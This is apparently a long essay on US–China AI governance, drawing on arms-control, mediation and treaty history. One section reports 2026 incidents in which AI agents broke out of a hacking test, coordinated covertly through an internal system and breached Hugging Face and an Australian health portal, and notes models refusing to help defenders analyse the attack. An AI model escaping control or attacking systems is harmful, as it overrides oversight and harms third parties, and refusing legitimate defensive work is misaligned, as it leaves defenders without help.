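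The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 went better. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. At the opening session Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, startled the delegates by naming the ships each country should scrap. The resulting treaty fixed the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy.

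In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht attributes the timing to politics. Reasonable arguments against the naval arms race had achieved nothing for years, and the opportunity came only when Britain could no longer afford more ships and the United States had little need for them.

The United States was rich enough to outbuild everyone, but it agreed to equality with Britain because winning was no longer worth the money. The payoff model leaves out the expense of racing. If that expense is 30 for the confident leader, the value of racing falls from 65 to 35, and an equal split becomes as good as continuing to race.

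This route to agreement doesn't require a disaster, but it may be hard to follow with AI. Legislatures pay for battleships out of taxes, whereas most frontier AI is funded by private companies whose investors expect to profit. One industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, but little of that strains government budgets as a navy does. If investors lost confidence, the companies might slow down without any treaty, or they might ask their governments for help to keep going.

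Competition also continued under the naval agreement, as the powers went on building cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Still, the treaty limited the most expensive ships for fourteen years, which was a considerable result.

### Does agreement have to wait for a disaster?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They argue that the United States and China put national advantage first, and that better summits will not change this. They think a crisis might, because it makes leaders decide quickly and weakens those who would normally block a decision, but they don't consider a crisis desirable.

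After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new rules for bank capital. All the major economies had suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble had spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to act.

In the smaller WannaCry attack of May 2017, malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready.

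The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than seven million people by official counts and probably several times that number, but governments still mostly acted separately.

The worst of these disasters produced the least coordination, so severity alone seems a poor guide to whether governments will coordinate. Shared harm, agreement on the cause and existing institutions look more important. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar point about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, after which governments could negotiate new safety conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

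An AI disaster might have none of these advantages. It might hurt only one country, and that country might suspect a deliberate attack. The cases also can't show that a crisis is necessary, since they were selected for being crises. Governments sometimes act before a crisis. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, banned military bases and nuclear tests on a continent where no arms race had begun.

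Leicht is even more doubtful about acting first and thinks that building meaningful institutions ahead of the technology is nearly impossible. One of Leicht's reasons is that the United States needs little from other countries on AI. Another is that enforceable rules would expose secrets that both the United States and China want to protect. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, began as technical market regulation and almost failed when AI became politically important halfway through.

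Leicht expects narrow deals in response to particular events, and compares them to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The US–China dialogue partly fits this prediction, since it is narrow and political leaders run it. But the American government proposed the incident notifications, which suggests it does now want something on AI from another country.

The obvious objection to waiting for a disaster is that governments might have no chance to apply its lesson, for example if an AI system escaped control permanently or someone used one to start a pandemic. Leicht concedes that anyone who waits until the situation is entirely clear may start far too late. Zartman saw the same problem in his own theory, because if parties negotiate only when a conflict hurts them, preventive diplomacy looks unpromising, and making a conflict ripe for negotiation means making it worse.

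Smaller warnings would be safer than a crisis, but they may not be enough to bring governments to negotiate. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to make the danger of nuclear war vivid. The hotline and the partial test ban followed in 1963. Weisiger doubts that governments became much more open to arms control because of false alarms or the Able Archer exercise of 1983, in which routine manoeuvres looked like preparations for an attack.

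The Cuban crisis frightened leaders badly without causing the war they feared. Nobody can plan on such a crisis, and gambling on one would be reckless. Zartman's emphasis on perception suggests a safer approach, because leaders can be persuaded of a danger before it harms them. A convincing demonstration of a model's capabilities, or an exercise in which ministers have to respond to a runaway system, might have some of the same effect.

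The two sides of this dispute are closer than they appear on what to do now. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaty texts and agree on red lines before a crisis, while Leicht wants short, modular proposals that tired leaders could adopt at a late-night emergency meeting. Both kinds of preparation would also be useful if the opportunity came without a disaster.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

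The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Sullivan said the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in continuing the dialogue, and that this had changed within weeks. The episode counts against the strongest version of the crisis argument, since the two governments agreed to talk after seeing what a model could do, before any publicly known disaster.

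The incidents with autonomous agents came next. In July, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards broke out of a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes how the agents turned an internal software system into a message board and used it to coordinate without human direction. They reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

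The break-in at the Australian government's health statistics portal had happened earlier, on June 18. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered it on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. The Australian government believes the agent did not reach personal medical data. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

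These events seem to have changed what the governments discussed. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that by September Bessent was listing "uncontrollable agents", as well as terrorists and criminals, among the dangers the two countries should agree on. The breaches probably also helped bring about the agreement on an incident channel, though American officials had wanted one since before the May summit.

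There is much less evidence that the incidents changed the governments' views on racing. Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". On this view, American companies need to behave better, and an agreement with China would add little. This matches the last row of the payoff table, in which a government may worry more about AI without becoming more willing to make a deal.

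Fear of losing also remained strong. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that some heads of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for slower development, but that Trump resisted because he thought slowing down would help China catch up. Bessent had warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. A government that sees defeat this way places enormous value on winning.

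China's position is harder to judge. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that its foreign ministry pushed back on the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". Scott Kennedy, an adviser at the American think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders see several AI races, and care more about spreading AI through industry than about building the most general system. If so, they may value that system less than the Americans do and see less reason to make concessions for an agreement about it.

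Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that this indifference is real. He says leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain about their lack of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. If Chinese officials came to share that view, China might become more willing to bargain, but the American government would probably become less willing, and a mutually hurting stalemate requires pain on both sides.

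The Hugging Face breach even provided an argument against some restrictions. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that leading American models refused to process the data needed to analyse the attack, because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to contain the attack.

### Signs to look for

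Zartman and de Soto, in *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, advise mediators to examine both events and what leaders say about them. The best evidence of a stalemate is a serious but failed attempt to break it. The growing burden of a conflict matters more when it exceeds what leaders had told the public to expect, or when it forces a government to give up something popular. Who suffers also matters. White South Africans, for example, began to take notice of the war in Angola when the dead included white soldiers.

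The table adapts this advice to an AI race.

| What to examine | The time may be right if | The time is probably wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to pull ahead | An expensive push has failed to change the balance, and officials admit it | Officials still expect the next model or export rule to decide the race |
| Costs | Leaders complain of costs that they have to bear themselves | Companies pay, or the harm seems distant |
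| Danger | Both governments think an agreement would make them safer | One government thinks it can manage the danger alone |
| Trust in the exchange | Officials expect the other side to repay a concession | Officials describe the other side's proposals as traps |
| Message at home | Leaders explain why restraint serves the country | Leaders promise victory or warn that losing would be fatal |
| Small commitments | Both governments staff and test what they have agreed | Meetings slip and nobody knows whom to call |

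No single sign settles whether the time is right. Leaders may talk of victory in public while they look for a way out in private. Weisiger notes that when a government seems too eager for arms control, its rivals can use that eagerness to demand political concessions. A change in private messages may therefore come before any change in speeches.

By December 2026, most public signs suggested that the time was not right for a binding limit on frontier AI. Both governments still hoped to win the race, and neither had publicly argued that an agreement with the other would make it safer than its own efforts would. The signs were better for agreements to warn each other about incidents and to share information about testing, which would require little of either government and would not restrict the race.

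There is still work to do when the time is not right for a deal. Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated over Angola and Namibia in the 1980s, spent years on the problem before the fighting reached a stalemate in 1987 and 1988. For such periods, he advised staying available to the parties and giving them fresh ideas, without getting bogged down in the details early.

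## Using unofficial contacts, secret channels and mediators

Governments that are not ready to negotiate can still find out what an agreement might look like. They can leave the first discussions to experts, send an envoy to talk in secret, or ask a third party to help.

### What unofficial talks can do

Track II talks bring together academics, former officials and people from industry. A variant called Track 1.5 adds some serving officials. Many participants have close ties to their governments, but they speak only for themselves.

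In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in unofficial US–China talks, says that such talks give governments "total deniability". An American expert can ask whether China might tolerate a rule on reporting AI accidents, and if the answer is no, the American government has lost nothing. Edelman adds that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so they depend on outsiders to think problems through.

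Unofficial talks can also build common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, raises the concern that American and Chinese developers might each skip a safety measure because they expect the other side to. If each side would adopt the measure as long as the other did, each needs to know that the other shares its concern. A public statement signed by experts from both countries would help, although the signatories can't promise that anyone will follow their advice.

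### The Pugwash conferences

The best-known precedent began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings became regular.

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to catch secret underground nuclear tests. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to allow three of these "black boxes" on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The idea had gone from an unofficial meeting to a leader's letter in about three months. But it may have started with the Soviet government, which chose the scientists who could travel. Guest and colleagues note that the Soviet participants had closer links to their government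 than the Americans had to theirs.

The black boxes did not produce a ban on underground tests, which the 1963 treaty left out. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately said that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean's figure had been eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but the Soviet Union stayed at three. The private talks had made the disagreement worse, because the two sides had no agreed record of what Dean had said.

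Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. At a conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most of their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still making the case for missile defence to President Johnson. His government signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contact with Americans helped Soviet scientists argue for limits at home.

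But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change their minds. Their own missile defense system around Moscow had serious technical problems, and by 1969 the United States was planning a system that they wanted to stop. The sequence of events fits either explanation. Pugwash probably gave Soviet officials arguments that became useful once they had their own reasons to want limits. That was a real contribution, but a smaller one than Pugwash's admirers sometimes suggest.

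### The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel

Unlike Pugwash scientists, the people in a back-channel can speak for their leaders. In the earlier example of data-centre inspections, one government wanted at least four a year and the other would accept at most ten. If the second government mentioned ten in public, the first would treat ten as the starting point, and the second's critics at home would call the offer a surrender. In secret, its envoy can say that ten might be possible in return for something else, and can withdraw the suggestion if the reply is disappointing. Both sides still have reason to bluff, but they don't have to defend their bluffs in public.

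The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) show both the benefits and the drawbacks of secret channels. From February 1969, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The official talks opened that November, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. By early 1971 the official talks had stalled because the Soviet Union wanted to limit only missile defences, while the United States also wanted to limit offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building quickly.

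On May 20, 1971, the two governments announced a formula that Kissinger and Dobrynin had worked out. The governments would concentrate on a treaty about defences and agree on some offensive limits at the same time. This broke the deadlock and led to the agreements that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow a year later. Smith, whose delegation had been negotiating the same subject, learned of the formula only shortly before the public did.

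Leaving out the delegation caused problems. Kissinger had been vague about whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines, and the Soviet side then said they would not. American negotiators spent much of the following year trying to get them included. The final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missile launchers and the United States 710. Smith thought that Kissinger had weakened the American position by negotiating without specialists. Kissinger argued that the United States had no programme that could have produced more submarines in time, so even a high ceiling restrained only the Soviet Union.

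Smith's complaint about the method is hard to answer, though Kissinger may have been right about the numbers. Dobrynin reported to leaders who also instructed the Soviet delegation, so Moscow could compare the two sets of talks, while the American delegation could see only its own.

An envoy on AI could easily make the same kind of mistake. For example, a promise to test models before "release" might not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally, and those may be its most capable. Leaders could settle the principle through a secret channel and still have a few technical specialists check the wording before anyone accepts it. No secret US–China channel on AI has come to light, but one may exist, since a well-run channel would stay secret.

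### What research on mediation has found

A mediator can do anything from booking a room to paying for a settlement. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared three styles in international crises from 1918 to 2001:

- Facilitation: the mediator hosts talks, carries messages and clears up misunderstandings.
- Formulation: the mediator also proposes terms.
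- Manipulation: the mediator offers rewards or threatens penalties.

Manipulation did most to raise the chance of a formal agreement and to help end the crisis, while facilitation was best at reducing tension lastingly. A mediator's choice between them might therefore reasonably depend on whether a quick agreement or long-term stability matters more.

Comparing settlement rates in mediated and unmediated conflicts can mislead, because mediators don't choose conflicts at random. In a hypothetical set of 100 conflicts, half are easy and half are hard. Without a mediator, 60 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones end in a settlement, and a mediator raises each rate by ten percentage points. If mediators take on 40 hard conflicts and 10 easy ones, they settle 19 of their 50, or 38 per cent. The other 50 conflicts produce 26 settlements, or 52 per cent, so mediation looks harmful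 even though it makes settlement more likely in both easy and hard conflicts.

Real mediators do seem to get hard cases. A study of 319 episodes of civil war between 1946 and 2004 found that mediators were more likely to be involved in intense wars and in stalemates that were painful for both sides. To correct for this, the researchers used one equation to estimate whether a conflict gets a mediator and another to estimate whether the mediation succeeds, allowing for hidden factors that affect both. After the correction, forceful strategies and joint efforts by several mediators still did better. The method works best with a variable that affects whether a mediator gets involved but has no effect on the result, and such variables are rare.

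Politics at home also affects whether leaders accept a mediator. In crises since the First World War, mediation was more likely when leaders risked punishment at home for seeking peace. A concession may look less like weakness if a respected outsider has asked for it.

The long-term results of mediation are less encouraging. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, again used crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helps the parties reach a settlement, but that the settlement can be less durable. Beardsley argues that a mediator's rewards and pressure make a deal attractive for a while, but later the mediator loses interest or influence, the parties' demands change, and the deal no longer suits them. Svensson and Lundgren, in *Patterns of Peacemaking*, likewise report that mediation makes short-term settlement more likely, with no evidence of a positive long-term effect.

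This is not a reason to refuse a mediator's help. *The Mediation Dilemma*, The National's review of Beardsley's later book, points out that direct talks can also fail and that insincere parties can use them to stall. According to the review, Beardsley concedes that mediation can be the better choice even when the prospects for lasting peace are poor.

### How far this applies to AI

The research covers wars and crises, in which delay leads to deaths and outsiders can offer troops, money or recognition. The United States and China are not fighting, and no outsider has that kind of leverage over both, so the finding that manipulation produces agreements and Beardsley's warning about what happens when the rewards stop are of little use here. The finding on facilitation may apply better, since misunderstandings also arise without a war, but nobody has tested it on a large set of peacetime technology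 talks.

US-Soviet arms control provides hardly any cases for testing whether mediators help, because the two countries negotiated SALT and the INF Treaty directly. The closest case came in April 1962, when eight non-aligned countries at the Geneva disarmament conference proposed that an international commission of scientists assess underground events suspected of being nuclear tests. Both superpowers accepted the proposal as a basis for discussion, then disagreed about whether it required inspections. The eight countries had no way to make either superpower want the compromise they had drafted.

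### Unofficial talks on AI since 2019

Unofficial talks on AI have been more common than official ones. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two focused on frontier safety. The participants were mainly specialists in foreign policy and military affairs, with fewer scientists or people from industry. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a newer Concordia count of twelve. The same few dozen people may be attending many of these dialogues, so the count may overstate the range of ideas.

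The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one of the longest unofficial dialogues, on AI and national security, since 2019. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, private foundations paid for it, and its most tangible product is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The participants have also produced a paper on AI risks from non-state actors, a subject that Bessent put at the centre of the official talks in May. The dialogue may have influenced that choice, or both groups may have noticed the same danger.

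MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit the dialogue with helping to prepare the official Geneva meeting of May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, calls that meeting "shambolic" and badly prepared, so if the dialogue did help, the preparation didn't reach the people who needed it. Unofficial talks can evidently go well even when official ones don't. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a meeting held the same month between American and Chinese experts with close government ties as a well-planned and deeper exchange.

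The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more technical. Leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, convened the first in Oxford in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Beijing statement of March 2024 recommended red lines that AI development should not cross. China's premier, Li Qiang, had already spoken of red lines for AI at Davos that January, so he can't have got the idea from the statement. But the statement showed that prominent scientists in both countries were willing to endorse red lines publicly.

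Scientists in Beijing may also have better access to officials than their titles suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Chinese network for AI safety, launched in February 2025, that involves Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. An American who hears a Chinese colleague endorse a proposal can't easily tell whether this is a personal view, an official signal or the only safe thing to say.

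### Running the talks

Organisers mostly have to decide how much to reveal and which participants to invite back. The table lists the main choices in the guide by Guest and colleagues, with the case against each.

| Choice | Reason to do it | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep participants' names secret | People in sensitive jobs can come and speak freely | Outsiders can't judge how seriously to take the result |
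| Publish a joint readout | Each country learns that the other's experts share its worries | Participants may spend their time on wording |
| Invite the same people each time | They come to trust one another | Fewer people in each country have useful contacts |
| Add people from other countries | The meeting looks less like a contest between two rivals | Disputes that concern only the two may get less time |

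Organisers can combine some of these choices. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) was published after four days of talks in Beijing in October 2025. It lists the members of both delegations, but the discussions were off the record. Guest and colleagues also suggest announcing only some of the participants' names.

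A facilitator should know the subject well enough to notice when people are using one word for two things, and to supply technical results that some participants haven't seen. Guest and colleagues recommend splitting a deadlocked meeting into small groups. They also advise against dwelling on military uses of AI, because doing so encourages people to think about winning. China-US Focus, however, considers simulations of AI-related conflicts among the most valuable work of past exchanges. Whether to discuss military uses probably depends on the participants, since former generals can usefully rehearse a crisis but machine-learning researchers have little reason to debate targeting rules.

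Participants in unofficial talks could also reveal information that helps a rival. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish between spreading know-how and disclosing how capable a country's systems are. Even a conversation about safety can spread know-how. For instance, training a model on human feedback makes it easier to control, but also more useful to its owner. Participants can disclose capabilities by sharing a secret to build trust, or merely by mentioning what a company is investing in.

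It is less clear that disclosure makes a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which it does, and a later one in which it does only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They suggest discussing safer subjects, such as how to organise outside audits, where to draw red lines, and how to test whether a model could evade oversight.

A greater danger may be that the experts agree only with each other. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The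 poll is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but organisers should probably invite a few people who have taken part in failed negotiations.

Experts also need someone to report to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval will not produce results without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise the next step. Experts' proposals need those agencies too. A Track II organiser can at least ask, before the first meeting, which official in each capital has agreed to read the proposals.

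Some talks are for show. Kimmel notes that either government might want a dialogue to look responsible, to pad a summit communiqué or to put off binding rules. Track II talks are cheap enough to make this tempting. *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy*, by the funder Founders Pledge, records a grant of only $100,000 for the Brookings talks. But slow progress is weak evidence of bad faith. Hass says some rounds of the Brookings dialogue seemed to achieve nothing but were followed by sudden advances. A better test is whether participants bring back answers to questions they took home from the last meeting.

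By 2026, discussions among experts may have advanced beyond what governments could use. According to an article from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, experts have already discussed many of the technical issues, and the remaining obstacle is mainly political. In September the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, wrote that the Chinese government had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the official dialogue, which left the United States to propose most of the items. Chinese experts could help by drafting that agenda, since their government could disown the draft.

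### Who might host or mediate

Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland as meeting places because both have fairly good relations with the US and Chinese governments. Switzerland hosted the 2024 US–China talks, which show that a neutral venue can do little by itself. Britain began a formal AI dialogue with China in 2025, and the newsletter AI Safety in China suggested that this could keep China in contact with the West while US–China talks were stalled. But in the same period, China's ambassador in London complained that some people in Britain were defining national security too broadly.

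A mediator doesn't have to be neutral. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that a mediator who only wants a deal will always urge concessions, so its advice carries no information. If an ally of the United States says that a Chinese offer is sincere, American officials have more reason to believe the ally, because it would also suffer from being wrong. A research summary from PoliSciData gives this argument only qualified support and finds that unbiased mediators can be credible too. It also reports that powerful states tend to be more successful mediators, which is a problem here because the two most powerful states in AI are the ones in dispute.

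Neither government has shown much sign of wanting a mediator, and they agreed on the incident channel without one. China prefers the United Nations for setting worldwide rules, but that doesn't imply it wants help talking to Washington. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, said China would not accept risk assessments on terms the United States had set alone. A third country could help draft neutral terms, though the two governments could also do that themselves.

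In 1971, when the United States and China had no diplomatic relations, Pakistan carried the messages that led to Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing. The two governments can now contact each other directly, so a go-between would add little while they are talking. If they stopped talking, as they did on AI after 2024, it would help if they had already agreed on a country to pass messages that both would still answer.

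## Choosing who takes part and where

Governments can negotiate on frontier AI in pairs, in small groups, in coalitions of countries that already agree, or with every member of the United Nations. Since 2023 they have tried versions of all four. Decision rules differ between forums, so a country that can block a text in one may only be able to object to it in another.

### What changes as the numbers grow

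In the earlier example, two governments could agree on anything from four to ten inspections of large data centres a year. Suppose a third government joins and will accept at most six, because it hosts foreign data centres and doesn't want to drive them away. The range shrinks to between four and six. If a fourth government insists on at least eight, no number is acceptable to all four. A new party with a veto can widen the range only if it brings something to trade, such as money for better inspection equipment.

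The risk of a veto grows quickly with the number of governments. If each government has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept it is 90 per cent with two governments, 24 per cent with 28, and about one in 700 with 128. Real governments follow their allies and have no strong view on most clauses, so the true odds are better. Objections usually come from a few governments that care a great deal, so a large meeting can work if those few have agreed beforehand.

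A country left out of an agreement can do what the members have promised not to do, or host companies that want to escape the rules. For now, outsiders can do little of this in frontier AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group had recorded, and China about 15 per cent. But a strict limit in those two countries would give companies a reason to build elsewhere. Outsiders may also refuse to apply rules they had no part in writing, which would matter if the members later needed them to check chip shipments.

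### Starting small and adding members

In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that cooperation usually goes deeper if the states that want it most start it and admit others later. They were responding to people who wanted to admit reluctant states early, hoping that membership would change them.

Suppose five governments want 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 inspections a year, and the founding members adopt the number that the middle one among them wants. The rule is six inspections if all five are founders, but eight if only the first three are. The other two can join once they would rather accept eight than stay outside. If changing the rule takes three quarters of the members, the newcomers can't lower the number, because only three of the five want fewer than eight.

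The European Union fits this pattern. Six countries created its forerunners in the 1950s, and later applicants had to accept most of the existing rules. But one successful case can't show that starting small caused the success. Michael Gilligan also pointed out in 2004 that the theory assumes every member must follow the same rule. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join without weakening anyone else's. In 2013, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues looked at more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined those with very specific obligations. Offers of assistance attracted countries, and monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter them. I expect countries to be less tolerant of AI inspections, which could expose military secrets more often than environmental inspections do.

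Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal tried in 2001 to predict an agreement's membership from the problem it has to solve. They expected few members where states are tempted to cheat or are unsure of each other's intentions. They expected more where the main dispute is over who gets what, because extra members make more trades possible. Alexander Wendt objected that governments also act on ideas about who deserves to be included, and that explaining past designs isn't enough to decide what to design next. Both objections are fair, but the distinction is still useful. The main problem with a limit on frontier training is that states may cheat, while access to AI is a dispute over who gets what, so the two subjects may need different forums.

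Downs and colleagues advise starting with the most willing states. This is harder to apply to AI, because the United States and China matter most to any limit on frontier AI and are among the least willing to accept one. Organisers therefore have to choose between starting with a few powerful states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and starting with a few willing ones, as the landmine treaty did.

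### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which began meeting in Geneva in 1962. The committee had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned ones, including India, Mexico and Sweden. The United States and the Soviet Union were permanent co-chairs.

The superpowers' 1965 draft treaties conflicted over a NATO plan for a shared nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The committee could do little to resolve this, and the two governments settled it privately in late 1966, after the Americans had lost interest in the shared force. In August 1967 they gave the committee separate but identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank because they still disagreed about it.

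The other members then sought changes. The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. After Mexico and others pressed for more, the January 1968 draft obliged the parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and included a stronger promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. In June the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

Almost every country eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so negotiating it in a committee worked well, but the approach had gaps. India sat on the committee throughout but refused to sign because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to build them. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. France left its seat on the committee empty, China never had one, and both stayed out of the treaty until 1992.

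The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a limited precedent for AI. The superpowers agreed to it because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and it required them to give up little. An American and Chinese plan to keep dangerous models away from criminals would be similar, but a plan to restrain their own laboratories would not. If they agreed only to keep models away from criminals, other countries might see the deal as discriminatory, as India saw the treaty.

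### The landmine treaty

Governments first tried to restrict anti-personnel mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose members decide by consensus. A review of its rules ended in May 1996 with tighter restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada invited countries that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Fifty took part, and at the end of the meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty within fourteen months.

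In the talks on banning anti-personnel mines, countries had to accept the aim of a ban before they could negotiate. Austria wrote the early drafts, and campaigners and the Red Cross helped to build support. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States arrived late with requests, including an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay. Without a veto, it could not force the others to agree. It withdrew its proposals and did not sign the treaty, which 122 countries signed that December.

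The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines and the legal trade nearly disappeared. The United States hardly used such mines after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has used them there on a huge scale. The ban had lasted well among countries that felt safe, but in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

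A limit on training frontier models would cover very few models without the United States and China, whereas a landmine ban does some good in each country that adopts it, whatever the others do. A coalition without those two countries could still agree on what to demand from companies that sell AI to its members, or on how quickly those companies must report an accident.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

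The forum that Canada abandoned in 1996 is still discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Its members held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A review conference in 2021 ended without progress, and The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked moves towards binding rules. The group then received a new mandate, which Stop Killer Robots criticised in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) for letting the group go on collecting ideas. The mandate allowed ten days of meetings a year and again required consensus.

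Most members wanted more from the next review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision.

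Russia did so on the first day. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke last, and that the session broke up although no other country supported the demand. Løvold (2026), whose organisation favours a treaty, describes the rest of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority first proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed alternatives to most of the important words in the text. On Friday theText became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning it became a plan to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the prohibitions and to the word "negotiate", and both were removed by half past three.

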